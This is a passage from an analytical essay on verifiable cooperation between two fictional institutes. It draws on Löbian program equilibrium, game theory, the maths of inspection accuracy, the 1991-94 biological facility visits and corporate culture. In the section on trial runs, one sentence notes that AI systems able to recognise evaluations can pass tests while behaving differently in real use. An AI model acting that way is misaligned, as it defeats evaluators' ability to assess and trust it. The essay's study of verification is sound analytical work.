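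Critch explained in *Open technical problem* (2022) that this form is attractive because human documents often refer to themselves, whereas sentences rarely do. Nobody is puzzled when a lease mentions "this agreement". He noted that one can already build a self-referring proof using Löb's theorem, and that the hard part is to prove the theorem this way without first proving it in the usual way. The result may not be much simpler, because a proof cannot begin by checking all of its own lines. It would have to check the checking as well, and so on without end. It therefore needs an indirect way of referring to itself, which Ψ already supplies.

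Payor's lemma offers a way around the problem, since its proof does not use Ψ. A participant in the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proposed a related rule for two parties. Under this rule, Alder ships if it can establish that Birch would ship if it were evident that Alder was going to. Birch has the same rule about Alder. The managers could then reason as follows:

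- Suppose it is evident that Alder will ship.
- Then it is also evident that Alder will ship if Birch's shipping is evident, because Alder will ship in any case.
- That is the condition in Birch's rule, so Birch ships.
- It follows that Birch ships if Alder's shipping is evident. This is the condition in Alder's rule, so Alder ships.

The same steps with the names exchanged show that Birch ships. No step assumes the conclusion or relies on a document's claim that it is itself reliable, so an affidavit that set out this reasoning would be more persuasive than one that only stated a prediction. The participant preferred the rule for a different reason. They thought agents should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. In the original affidavit, each institution instead waits to learn what will happen.

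The new rule still depends heavily on what "evident" means. In the formal version, it means that a proof of any length exists. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), which presents five arrangements of this sort, concedes that this makes the model less realistic, because the parties have limited time to reason about each other. For the managers, "evident" has to mean something like "clear to any competent reader of the records". If Alder's manager suspects that Birch's manager will fail to follow the second step, she can't conclude that he will release his crate.

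Critch's *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* (2023) also tries to show that Löb's argument can work in ordinary language. In its example, a host sends you the message "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited." Something is implicit here if it follows from what you know. You then consider the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited", which plays the part of Ψ, and after several steps you conclude that you are invited. Critch warns that this is not a theorem about real people, who may accept every premise and remain unconvinced.

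A companion post, *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, calls cooperation *functionally Löbian* when people cooperate because they anticipate cooperation, and *procedurally Löbian* when their thinking also resembles the steps of the proof. Critch guesses, without systematic study, that about 40% of his own intuitive cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian and that 10% is also procedurally Löbian. He excludes cooperation from duty, such as when a farm inspector collects her colleague every morning because it is her job, regardless of how the colleague behaves. Much of what staff do in organisations looks like this. If Alder's staff would ship simply because the handbook told them to, Alder would not be a DUPOC-like institution, and Birch could exploit it.

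Institutions have degrees of confidence rather than proofs, so a version of the argument for uncertain reasoners would help. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) offers one, though its author had not confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, agents cooperate once their confidence passes a threshold, but each must be able to reason about its own beliefs with unlimited precision. An institution may be unable to do this, since the members of its board may not agree on what the board believes.

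*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes the general method, which is to pick a desirable statement, arrange matters so that believing it will provably make it true, and then use Löb's theorem to obtain the belief. Alder and Birch can carry out the second step by reforming themselves. Programs that search for proofs then get the belief from the theorem, but two dispatch managers need another source for it.

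### The affidavit as a way to coordinate

This leads to a more modest reading of the affidavit. Suppose both policies really do bind. Each institute then chooses as though keeping its instrument when the other ships carried a penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 2, the table becomes:

| | Birch ships | Birch keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder ships** | 2, 2 | -1, 1 |
| **Alder keeps** | 1, -1 | 0, 0 |

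These numbers describe how the institutes choose. In money, an institute that cheated would still get 3.

Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each institute wants to ship if the other ships and keep if the other keeps, so there are two equilibria without random choice, one where both ship and one where both keep. With a penalty of 2, shipping is better when the other is more than 50% likely to ship. In general the threshold is 1 divided by the penalty, so requiring 90% confidence before shipping corresponds to a penalty of about 1.1.

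On this reading, the new policies have already made the important change by turning a dilemma into a coordination problem. The affidavit only indicates which equilibrium both sides should expect. Moulin, whom Critch and colleagues quote, calls Nash equilibria self-fulfilling prophecies. They come about when all the players bet on the same one, and for this the players need a statement, from a mediator or a theory, of what each should do. The affidavit looks very much like such a statement.

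If so, Critch and colleagues' complaint about a mediator's recommendation applies to it, because Alder's manager has been told what to expect but not why Birch will comply. They answer that such an endless regress can sometimes collapse into a single observation that both sides will cooperate, as it does for two DUPOCs.

This answer is decisive for the programs because the existence of a proof determines what they do, but nothing comparable determines what a manager will conclude. If both managers hold their crates on Monday because neither was convinced that the other would cooperate, both have followed their instructions. Gauthier's constrained maximisers could wait for each other in the same way. The assurance game is therefore the better model of two institutions, at least until someone shows that their members would reliably accept the circular argument.

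This is still progress for Alder and Birch because, unlike in the original dilemma, an institute that believes the prediction has every reason to ship. The remaining task is to make the prediction believable.

### Why a signature may carry no information

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talk can fail even here. In his example each player chooses A or B and receives the following:

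| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 7 | 8 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 9 |

Both players do best if both play B. But B is risky, and a player should choose it only if the other is more than seven-eighths likely to choose it too. Suppose the players meet first and agree to play B. A player who intends to play A will also agree, since she gets 8 if the other plays B and only 7 otherwise. Each player would make the promise whatever she intended, so the promise gives the other no evidence of what she will do.

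The same is true of Alder's signature. Even if Alder plans to keep its own instrument, it wants Birch's, so it will sign anything that makes Birch more likely to send it.

Part of the reply is that the affidavit comes with inspection records. Birch's own people have spent a month examining Alder's policy, so Birch does not have to take Alder's word for it. But the records show only that Alder will ship if it expects Birch to ship. The signature is still needed to show that Alder does expect this, and Aumann's argument still applies to the signature.

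A better reply starts from what an institute with a real policy could gain by lying. Alder could sign while planning to keep, but the lie would help it only if the signature persuaded Birch to ship. If Alder is confident that it will, then Alder expects Birch to ship, and its own policy requires it to ship too. If Alder is sure that the signature won't affect what Birch does, it gains nothing by signing.

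These two cases leave a gap between them. Suppose Alder's policy requires 90% confidence and Alder thinks its signature has a 40% chance of persuading Birch. The policy allows Alder to keep its instrument, and signing brings it 1.2 on average. A stricter policy leaves a wider gap. An institute that requires near certainty before it cooperates is well protected against cheats, but its own signature is worth less.

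Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead people to the better outcome anyway. Gary Charness tested this in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, using a game of the same type in which one player could send the other a message. Messages worked well when senders chose them before deciding what to do, but much less well when senders had already decided. This fits the reply, since a sender who has not yet decided can still be influenced by the effect of her own message. Alder and Birch should therefore sign before either manager makes a decision, and each should know that the other has done so.

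### When common knowledge is nearly complete

Critch and colleagues want the inspection records to create common knowledge. They also suggest that probabilistic knowledge might be enough for institutions that are only partly visible to each other. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that players can fail to coordinate even when they fall just short of common knowledge.

His example also fits the two institutes. Both know that Birch has the right policy, but only Alder knows whether its own board has approved the reform, and Birch thinks it probably hasn't. Without approval, Alder will keep its instrument. If the board approves, Alder's computer sends Birch's a record of the decision. Birch's computer automatically confirms receipt, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the exchange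 lasts 100 messages on average. We assume that each institute ships only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to ship.

If Birch receives nothing, it concludes that Alder's board probably did not approve the reform, and it keeps. Suppose Alder has sent the record and heard nothing back. Either the record was lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which had a 0.99% chance. Birch keeps in the first case, which is slightly more likely, so Alder puts the chance that Birch will ship at no more than 49.75% and keeps too.

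Next, suppose Birch received the record and confirmed it but heard nothing more. It is again slightly more likely than not that its confirmation was lost. Alder would then be in the position just described and would keep, so Birch keeps too. The same reasoning applies at every later message. Neither institute ships even after 100 messages, although both know that the reform went through, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

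Rubinstein called the example paradoxical and found it hard to imagine that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would still hold back. Most managers would stop counting long before 17 and release the crate. But relying on this would be unwise, because the affidavit already requires managers to follow a subtle argument about what the other side will conclude.

The result also depends on how much confidence each side requires. A constrained maximiser with the standard payoffs ships when the chance of cooperation is above one third. If Alder is such a maximiser and Birch ships on receiving the record, the 49.75% chance is enough for Alder to ship, and the chain of doubts never starts. It would not be enough under a policy that requires something close to proof.

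The most useful reply is Dov Monderer and Dov Samet's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), which replaces knowledge with a fixed level of confidence. A fact is common 95% belief, for example, if both sides are at least 95% sure of it, both are at least 95% sure that both are, and so on without end. The signing of the affidavit is common 95% belief if the representatives sign it in one room and each side is at least 95% sure that the other has taken part and understood. Institutes that demand 90% confidence can then act on it. In the exchange of messages, by contrast, the side left waiting is never even 50% sure that its last message arrived.

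A joint signing is therefore much better than a long correspondence, however reliable the post is. In the example, the two dispatch managers, who control the crates, were not at the signing. Each received a copy separately, so neither can be sure that the other has read it. Alder and Birch would do better to have the managers and everyone else who can stop a crate sign the affidavit.

### Institutions that cooperate because they know too little

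Critch and colleagues add a warning for institutions that resemble CUPOD. Suppose Alder and Birch had each adopted a more generous policy of shipping its instrument unless it concludes that the other will keep. While they know little about each other, neither can reach that conclusion, so both ship and get 2. Then a new disclosure law opens their files, and each institution's staff read the other's policy. Somebody circulates a memo predicting that both will now keep. If both managers believe the memo, both keep, and the prediction comes true.

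The memo is like the affidavit, except that it makes the opposite prediction. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings, deliberately or not, to consider first switching from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies and culture.

The danger is less certain for people than for programs. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect because they are bound to find the self-fulfilling proof. For a manager, the two policies differ only when she is unsure what the other side will do. If she distrusts circular arguments, the memo will not persuade her, and she will ship under the generous policy. Under a DUPOC-like policy she would keep, because the affidavit would not persuade her either. An institution that doubts whether its staff would accept the hopeful argument has equal reason to doubt that they would accept the gloomy one, although fear can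 spread without any argument, as it does in a bank run.

A stronger reason for the advice does not depend on Löb's theorem. Once Birch can read that Alder ships whenever it is in doubt, Birch can make its own procedures too tangled for Alder to follow, keep its instrument and collect 3. DUPOC gives its partners the opposite incentive. Critch and colleagues point out that it cooperates only with those whose cooperation it can verify, so it does not reward opponents written in "spaghetti code".

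The order of these changes also matters. If both institutes adopt the stricter policy months before the inspection, neither can establish anything about the other in the meantime, and any exchange due in that period fails. Each then gains nothing, when both would have gained $2 million by giving each other the benefit of the doubt. If only Alder has changed its policy, Birch still ships its instrument, but Alder is unsure of Birch and keeps both instruments. It is safest for both to change on an agreed date, with the inspectors ready to start and no crates due to leave until they have finished.

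## Inspection: what it must reveal

The affidavit depends on inspectors who can tell a genuine policy from a sham. Whether they can depends less on how much evidence they see than on whether a dishonest plan would have changed it. If Alder's files would have been the same had it secretly decided to keep its instrument, Birch's inspectors could read every one and still not learn whether it had.

### When inspection adds nothing

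Duclaux and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. In their model, a program receives some information about its opponent instead of the complete code, and several different programs may produce the same information. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it has chosen and whatever it has learned about its opponent, it could get any move it likes from another program that looks exactly the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only possible outcomes are those that were already equilibria of the original game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

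In the proof, an institute's *set-up* is everything that determines what it will do. Suppose the set-ups of Alder and Birch form an equilibrium in which Alder makes move *a* and Birch makes move *b*, and let *u* be Alder's payoff.

1. Choose any move *x* open to Alder. By assumption, Alder has another set-up that looks the same to Birch and makes move *x*.
2. Birch can respond only to what it observes. Nothing it observes has changed, so it still makes move *b*.
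3. Switching therefore changes Alder's payoff from *u*(*a*, *b*) to *u*(*x*, *b*). Alder cannot gain by switching in equilibrium, so *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *b*) for every *x*.
4. The same reasoning applies to Birch. Neither institute can gain by changing its own move alone, so *a* and *b* are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium that involves no randomising remains an equilibrium under inspection, because each institute can adopt a set-up that ignores what it observes and always makes its equilibrium move. With the standard payoffs, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

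This happens even if only one institute is opaque. If only Alder can deviate undetected, step 3 still shows that Alder must make its best reply, which is to keep. Birch would then get -1 by shipping and can guarantee itself at least 0 by always keeping, so it keeps too.

Suppose, for example, that Alder gives Birch its complete rulebook but can replace its dispatch manager without Birch noticing. Birch is ready to ship, and Alder could have any of four set-ups:

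| Rulebook Birch reads | Manager Birch cannot see | Alder's crate |
|---|---|---|
| "Ship to a partner that will ship" | Follows the rulebook | Leaves |
| "Ship to a partner that will ship" | Has private orders to keep | Stays |
| "Always keep" | Follows the rulebook | Stays |
| "Always keep" | Has private orders to ship | Leaves |

Either rulebook is compatible with either move, so Birch learns nothing it can use, however carefully its lawyers read them. It would learn more from a single look at the loading dock on Monday. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result on employment contracts, which says that an extra measurement can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the employee did.

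Trial runs have the same weakness. Birch could send Alder small test exchanges and find that Alder honours every one. But if Alder can tell a test from the real exchange, it can pass every test and still keep the $1 million instrument. Tests deter cheating only if the tested party cannot tell them from the real exchange. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people who test AI systems face this problem when a system can recognise an evaluation.

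The theorem applies only if the hidden set-up looks exactly the same to Birch. If replacing the manager would leave even a faint trace, Alder's deviation is no longer strictly undetectable, but Birch might still miss the trace nearly every time. Whether cooperation is possible then depends on how often Birch would notice it.

### How often inspectors must be right

Suppose Alder chooses between a genuine policy of shipping and a sham that will keep the instrument. Birch inspects Alder, ships if Alder passes, and openly calls off the exchange if Alder fails, in which case both get 0. Let *d* be the probability that Birch catches a sham, and suppose for now that Birch never fails an honest institute. Alder gets 2 from the genuine policy. A sham gets 3 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, or 3(1 - *d*) on average. Honesty is at least as good if

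2 ≥ 3(1 - *d*), which means *d* ≥ 1/3.

Honesty is still Alder's better choice even if the inspector misses nearly two shams in three, because a sham raises Alder's payoff by only 1 when it succeeds and lowers it by 2 when it fails.

Now suppose Birch also fails honest institutes with probability *f*. The genuine policy then brings Alder 2(1 - *f*) on average, and the condition becomes

2(1 - *f*) ≥ 3(1 - *d*), which means *d* ≥ (1 + 2*f*)/3.

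If *f* is 0.1, honesty is worth 1.8 and *d* must be at least 0.4. If *f* is 0.5, *d* must be at least two thirds.

The required *d* depends on whether Birch tells Alder the result. If Birch silently kept its instrument after a false alarm, an honest Alder would ship and get -1, and *d* would have to be at least 0.43, as the model of translucent players implies when Alder is sure of Birch's good intentions. False alarms stop more exchanges when both sides inspect. If each wrongly fails an honest partner a tenth of the time, independently, two honest institutes complete only 81% of their exchanges and get 1.62 on average. A cheat always passes its partner because it wants the exchange to go ahead, so *d* must then be at least 0.46.

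An inspector can usually catch more shams by treating more things as suspicious, but this also raises *f*. Under the formula, a change that increases *f* by 0.1 is worth making only if it increases *d* by more than 0.067. The calculation also assumes that Birch is honest. If Birch's policy is a sham, Alder needs to catch it just as often.

### Cooperation at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial transparency using the same eight programs they had studied under full transparency. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. The probabilities were highest for programs that resembled the actual opponent in either behavior or code.

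They measured transparency as the average share of a player's initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that such information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of one third is equivalent to the answer to one question. The programs also had a caution level. At 0.8, a program cooperated if, given its information, there was at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

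Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which this happened for each caution level.

| Caution level | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
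|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. This is discouraging for institutions, because no inspection of an organisation is complete.

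The two columns differ even though they use the same measure of transparency. Cautious programs needed less information about behaviour than about code, and the reverse was true for less cautious ones. To judge an inspection, an institute therefore needs to know what the uncertainty was about as well as how much of it the inspection removed.

We can infer little about real institutions from the exact thresholds, because they depend on which eight programs took part and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but at higher caution levels it also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency. The programs also made no further inferences from the information they received. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight opponents produces a different set of probabilities, so a program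 given the method for calculating them could have identified its opponent exactly.

### Why a confident inspector may ignore the evidence

Even a very accurate inspection may fail to deter cheating if whoever relies on it decides afterwards how to interpret the result. Suppose Birch is certain that Alder has adopted a genuine policy, because honesty is the better choice when inspectors are this accurate. If Alder then fails the inspection, Birch will conclude that the inspectors made a mistake and cooperate anyway. Alder can foresee this and adopt a sham policy, so Birch's certainty removes Alder's incentive to be honest, which was the reason for that certainty.

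*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies games in which one player gains by committing to a move that the other player observes before choosing. It finds that even slight noise in the observation removes this advantage. If the second player is sure of what the first has done, they ignore any signal to the contrary, so the first player is free to do something else.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, argued that Bagwell's conclusion depends on players not randomising. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with some randomising that is close to the noise-free commitment outcome when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for larger games. Unless the payoffs are of an exceptional kind, at least one outcome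 of the noise-free game approximately survives when the noise is small.

In the case of Alder and Birch, suppose the inspectors misjudge 1% of honest institutes and 1% of shams. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, Alder adopts a sham about 2% of the time. After a failed inspection, there is still a one-third chance that Alder is honest, so Birch expects 0 whether it ships or calls off the exchange. Birch ships after about 66% of failed inspections, which makes honesty and cheating equally profitable for Alder. Alder gets 1.99 on average and Birch 1.94. If the error rate is 10%, Alder adopts a sham 18% of the time and Birch's average falls to 1.45.

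Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute in a laboratory. The first mover could profit by committing to a move if the second player believed it, but would have profited more by secretly choosing the alternative. In different groups, the signal telling the second player which move had been made was always right, wrong 1% of the time, or wrong 10% of the time. Each group had 20 first movers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, the number who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players do not behave as Bagwell predicted.

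But Alder and Birch are inexperienced and meet only once, so the closest figure to their situation is the 7 out of 20 who made the commitment in the first round with 10% noise. By later rounds, players had learned from several opponents how people usually responded.

Small inspection costs can cause a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to observe the first player's move, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were unobservable. If Birch were certain that Alder was honest, Birch would not pay for a month of inspections to confirm it, and Alder would then have no reason to be honest. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

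Birch can avoid both problems by binding itself in advance to carry out the inspection and to call off the exchange if Alder fails, whatever Birch believes by then. If inspectors are right 99% of the time, honesty is worth 1.98 to Alder and a sham only 0.03. The rule will sometimes require Birch to reject a partner it still believes is honest, and Alder must be able to see that Birch will follow it anyway.

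### Inspecting rules and inspecting records

Birch could also examine how Alder has treated other partners. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a large population whose members meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each game, a player sees a random sample of the partner's past moves against other people. A few members follow fixed habits whether or not these benefit them, which makes a record informative because someone who has often defected is more likely to defect again.

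If players gain more by defecting on a cooperator than on a defector, universal defection is the only stable outcome, however many of a partner's past moves they see, because they gain most by defecting on partners with clean records. If they gain more by defecting on a defector, cooperation can survive when they see at least two past moves. They then cooperate with partners whose observed moves include no defections, defect on those with two or more, and sometimes defect on those with one.

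Under the standard payoffs, defecting gains exactly 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, a borderline case that these two results don't cover. But Heller and Mohlin also consider players who see whether each sampled past encounter ended in conflict, meaning anything other than mutual cooperation, without learning who caused it. This information can sustain cooperation under the standard payoffs if the sample includes at least two encounters.

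A player gains 1 by cheating a cooperator, and a cooperator loses 3 when a later partner cheats, so deterring cheating takes roughly one third of a later defection, on average, for each conflict on a player's record. Since a conflict also marks the innocent partner's record, it leads to about two thirds of a new conflict, and conflicts die out. If deterrence required more than half a later defection for each mark, each conflict would lead to more than one new conflict, and cooperation would collapse.

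Inspection works best if players see only how their partner treated cooperators in the past. Heller and Mohlin prove that this can sustain cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can then defect against a defector without damaging their own record. More information can therefore undermine cooperation if it makes justified defection look like cheating.

A record cannot deter Alder in this way, since nobody else will hear what Alder does on Monday. In the theorem's terms, Alder's record on Monday morning is the same whichever move it is about to make. The record may still help Birch estimate what kind of institute Alder is. If Birch gets the record from Alder's former partners, Alder cannot rewrite it overnight as it could a rulebook.

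Birch learns most by comparing Alder's rules with its record. The record shows what Alder has done, but it may contain nothing comparable to a secret exchange worth millions. The rules cover situations that have never arisen, so Birch needs to know whether Alder follows them. Birch can look, for example, for occasions when the rules required Alder to give up something valuable and nobody would have noticed if Alder had kept it.

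### Secrets that inspection would expose

An honest institute may refuse inspection because it has secrets unrelated to the exchange. Suppose a full inspection would catch 80% of shams but also reveal manufacturing methods, a loss to Alder of 1.5. An honest Alder would then gain only 0.5 from the exchange. If Alder closes its laboratories to the inspectors, the loss might fall to 0.2, but if the inspectors then catch only 30% of shams, that is below the one third needed to make honesty Alder's better choice. Birch also cannot tell whether Alder closed the laboratories to protect its methods or to hide a plan to cheat.

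Some secrets are directly relevant to the exchange. Suppose only Birch knows that its instrument is worn and worth $1.5 million to Alder instead of $3 million. Alder would still gain from the exchange. But if Birch reveals the wear, Alder may demand extra payment, and if Birch says nothing, Alder may suspect the instrument is worthless and withdraw.

Birch could use one of the conditional devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. The device would release Birch's maintenance log only if Alder's device is committed to exchanging on equal terms for any instrument worth more than $1 million to Alder. Alder then gets the information it needs but cannot use it to bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices and describe cases in which conditional disclosure leads to full cooperation but unconditional disclosure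 does not.

A computer program can process a maintenance log, return one answer and delete the rest, but human inspectors cannot make themselves forget what they have read. Engineers have tried to solve this problem by having a machine examine the secret material for the inspector. In 2009, scientists demonstrated a prototype that checked plutonium with classified characteristics behind an "information barrier", designed to confirm that the material had agreed properties without revealing the measurements. This approach works for quantities that a detector can measure, but no comparable machine can examine a board of directors and report only whether it intends to keep an agreement.

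### Changes after the inspection

If Birch's inspectors leave on Friday and the crates leave on Monday, Alder has the weekend to change its plan. Suppose Birch would catch a sham during the inspection with probability *d*, and a change made afterwards with probability *e*. If Alder cheats, it will do so at whichever time is safer, so with no false alarms both *d* and *e* must be at least one third to deter it.

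Birch could keep an observer at the loading dock until the crate leaves, or reserve the right to return without warning. If a return visit would catch 80% of late changes, Birch would have to make one at least 42% of the time to raise *e* to one third. Alder could also make late changes harder, for example by letting both institutes seal the crate on Friday and hand it to a carrier that takes no further instructions.

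A month's notice before an inspection would also lower *d*, because Alder could use the time to remove evidence and rehearse its staff. But an honest institute needs some notice to protect unrelated secrets and arrange for the right people to be present.

### The biological facility visits, 1991-1994

Governments have tried mutual inspection when each side suspected the other of cheating. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons in violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection procedures. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, President Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two countries to visit facilities belonging to Biopreparat, an organisation that used civilian work as cover for weapons research. David Kelly, a British microbiologist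 who took part in all the visits that followed, described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research centre.

British and American teams visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December, some of which had contributed to a weapons programme before 1969. Much of what the visitors saw was ambiguous.

| Site | What the visitors found | The hosts' explanation | The visitors' conclusion |
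|---|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | No access to aerosol test chambers or plague laboratories | Quarantine | The hosts were hiding weapons work |
| Koltsovo | Staff who admitted to smallpox research | Senior officials contradicted the staff | The officials could not account for the research |
| Leningrad | Aerosol and explosive test chambers, milling machines | Agricultural projects and grinding salt | The hosts were disguising weapons work |
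| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | Dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict weapon-filling lines | Remains of the pre-1969 programme | The United States had a mothballed capability |

Kelly dismissed the Soviet conclusion about the American sites as an attempt to match Western accusations. He advised the British government, and the official reports were still secret when he wrote, so this is one side's account. But inspectors at the American sites did face a real problem, because they could not tell from a derelict filling line whether its owner would repair it in a crisis.

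In September 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to non-military sites. Western teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found signs of past weapons work, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. Russian teams then visited two Pfizer plants and an animal disease laboratory in the United States, and a medical company in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites still had anthrax production equipment from the 1940s because of the cost of destroying it. The Liverpool company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and Kelly thought it showed convincingly that it had never worked on weapons.

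The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said about the years up to 1991. Kelly also credits them with encouraging President Boris Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But the visits did not establish whether Russia had stopped, and Western experts still disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

Much of the difficulty was that a hidden programme could have looked like an abandoned one. Every Russian site the teams visited could serve peaceful or military purposes, so the same fermenter or test chamber could belong to a former weapons programme or a suspended one. Russia also never opened its military biological sites. It could have deviated undetected by moving all remaining weapons work there, since nothing the visitors saw would have changed.

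The hosts' preparations also made the visits less valuable. Long negotiations over access, team size and vaccinations before the 1991 visits gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and invent cover stories. The later agreement provided for 24 hours' notice, but hosts sometimes heard on a Friday about a visit planned for Monday, and Kelly thought the Russians had clearly prepared their sites. Disputes arose over the boundaries of three of the four sites visited in 1993 and 1994. Russia offered access to neighbouring facilities only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

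Secrecy caused trouble even where the hosts had no weapons to hide. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial information that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly says the industry's hostility was one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty in 2001. The agreed procedures let hosts restrict access to protect such information, but he concluded that this works only when the hosts are already very cooperative. Otherwise, visitors suspect that the hosts are hiding a violation wherever they restrict access.

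The two sides also failed to exchange disclosures. At a meeting in London in April 1994, Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. Russia's presentation that October fell well short of what the others expected. A conditional arrangement would have protected the British and American information, but it could not have made Russia disclose more.

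Reciprocity kept the visits going, but Kelly thought it also weakened them. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate a specific accusation, while return visits let Russia make accusations of its own and divert attention from itself. Alder and Birch face less of this danger because both want the exchange and neither is accused. For the same reason, the visits were a harder test than the affidavit would face. Russia had not adopted an open policy of cooperating with partners that cooperated, and the visitors were looking for proof of guilt.

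Kelly wanted Russia to give a complete account of its past and present activities. Inspectors can compare such an account with documents, equipment and defectors' testimony, so a government that is still hiding something has many more chances to get caught in a lie. He was also troubled that many senior directors who had taken part in the secret programme were still running the same institutes, a concern that examining fermenters could not settle.

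## Policies, personnel and culture: whether an organisation has a readable disposition

Equipment does not decide what an organisation will do. Its people decide, under rules that they may or may not follow, and some of them may have left before the decision falls due. Gauthier's argument needed an agent with a settled disposition that others could see. For Alder to count as such an agent, it must have:

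- a rule that settles the case at hand,
- staff who follow the rule even when breaking it would pay,
- enough stability for an inspector's findings to remain true until Alder acts, and
- outward signs that differ between organisations that will keep faith and those that won't.

DUPOC meets all these conditions automatically because its code is the rule, the computer follows that code, and the opponent reads the same file that the computer runs. An organisation can fail to meet any one of them even if nobody intends to cheat.

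### A rule for events that nobody foresaw

Suppose Birch's policy is to ship once it concludes that Alder will. A technician then finds a cracked lens in Birch's instrument that will take three weeks to repair. Birch could send the instrument as it is, repair it and send it late, or keep it and apologise. The policy doesn't cover this, and a dishonest institute could give the same excuse as an honest one.

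In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps proposed that a firm's culture helps it deal with such events. A set of study notes on the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), describes his model, in which one side moves first. With the standard payoffs, the argument runs as follows:

1. *A single encounter.* A partner ships on Monday, and the firm decides on Tuesday whether to ship in return. As with Hume's farmers, the partner foresees that the firm will keep both instruments, and sends nothing.
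2. *A firm that lasts.* The firm now meets a new partner every year, and each partner knows how it treated the earlier ones. Partners trust it as long as it has never cheated. As when Alder and Birch exchange instruments every year, honesty pays if the probability of another exchange is at least one third. No partner ever has to come back.
3. *Owners who do not last.* An owner who will retire at the end of the year doesn't care about later exchanges. But suppose she bought the firm's name for a price *p* and can sell it for *p* if it is still clean, while a name that has cheated is worthless. Honesty brings her 2, since the two prices cancel out, and cheating brings 3 - *p*. She stays honest if *p* is above 1.
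4. *Events that no contract covers.* All this requires later partners to be able to tell whether the firm kept faith. When something unforeseen happens, they have no written terms to compare with what the firm did. They need a principle simple enough to apply to cases that nobody had imagined.

Kreps used the term "corporate culture" for this principle and the means of communicating it within the firm. He wrote that it covers "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done" (quoted in Itoh 2016, *A Retrospective*). Superiors need to know the principle to apply it faithfully, and subordinates need to know it to check whether their superiors do.

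Birch might have the principle that a partner never bears a loss from a fault on Birch's side. Even though nobody was thinking of lenses when they wrote it, the principle requires Birch to lend or rent Alder a sound instrument until the repair is finished, and anyone who later reads the file can tell whether Birch did. A principle of doing whatever is fair in the circumstances would sometimes give a better answer, but outsiders could not distinguish a fair exception from a convenient one. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, similarly argue that social norms should be coarse, so that people can easily detect violations. The drawback is that Birch will sometimes pay for a fault that Alder would have overlooked.

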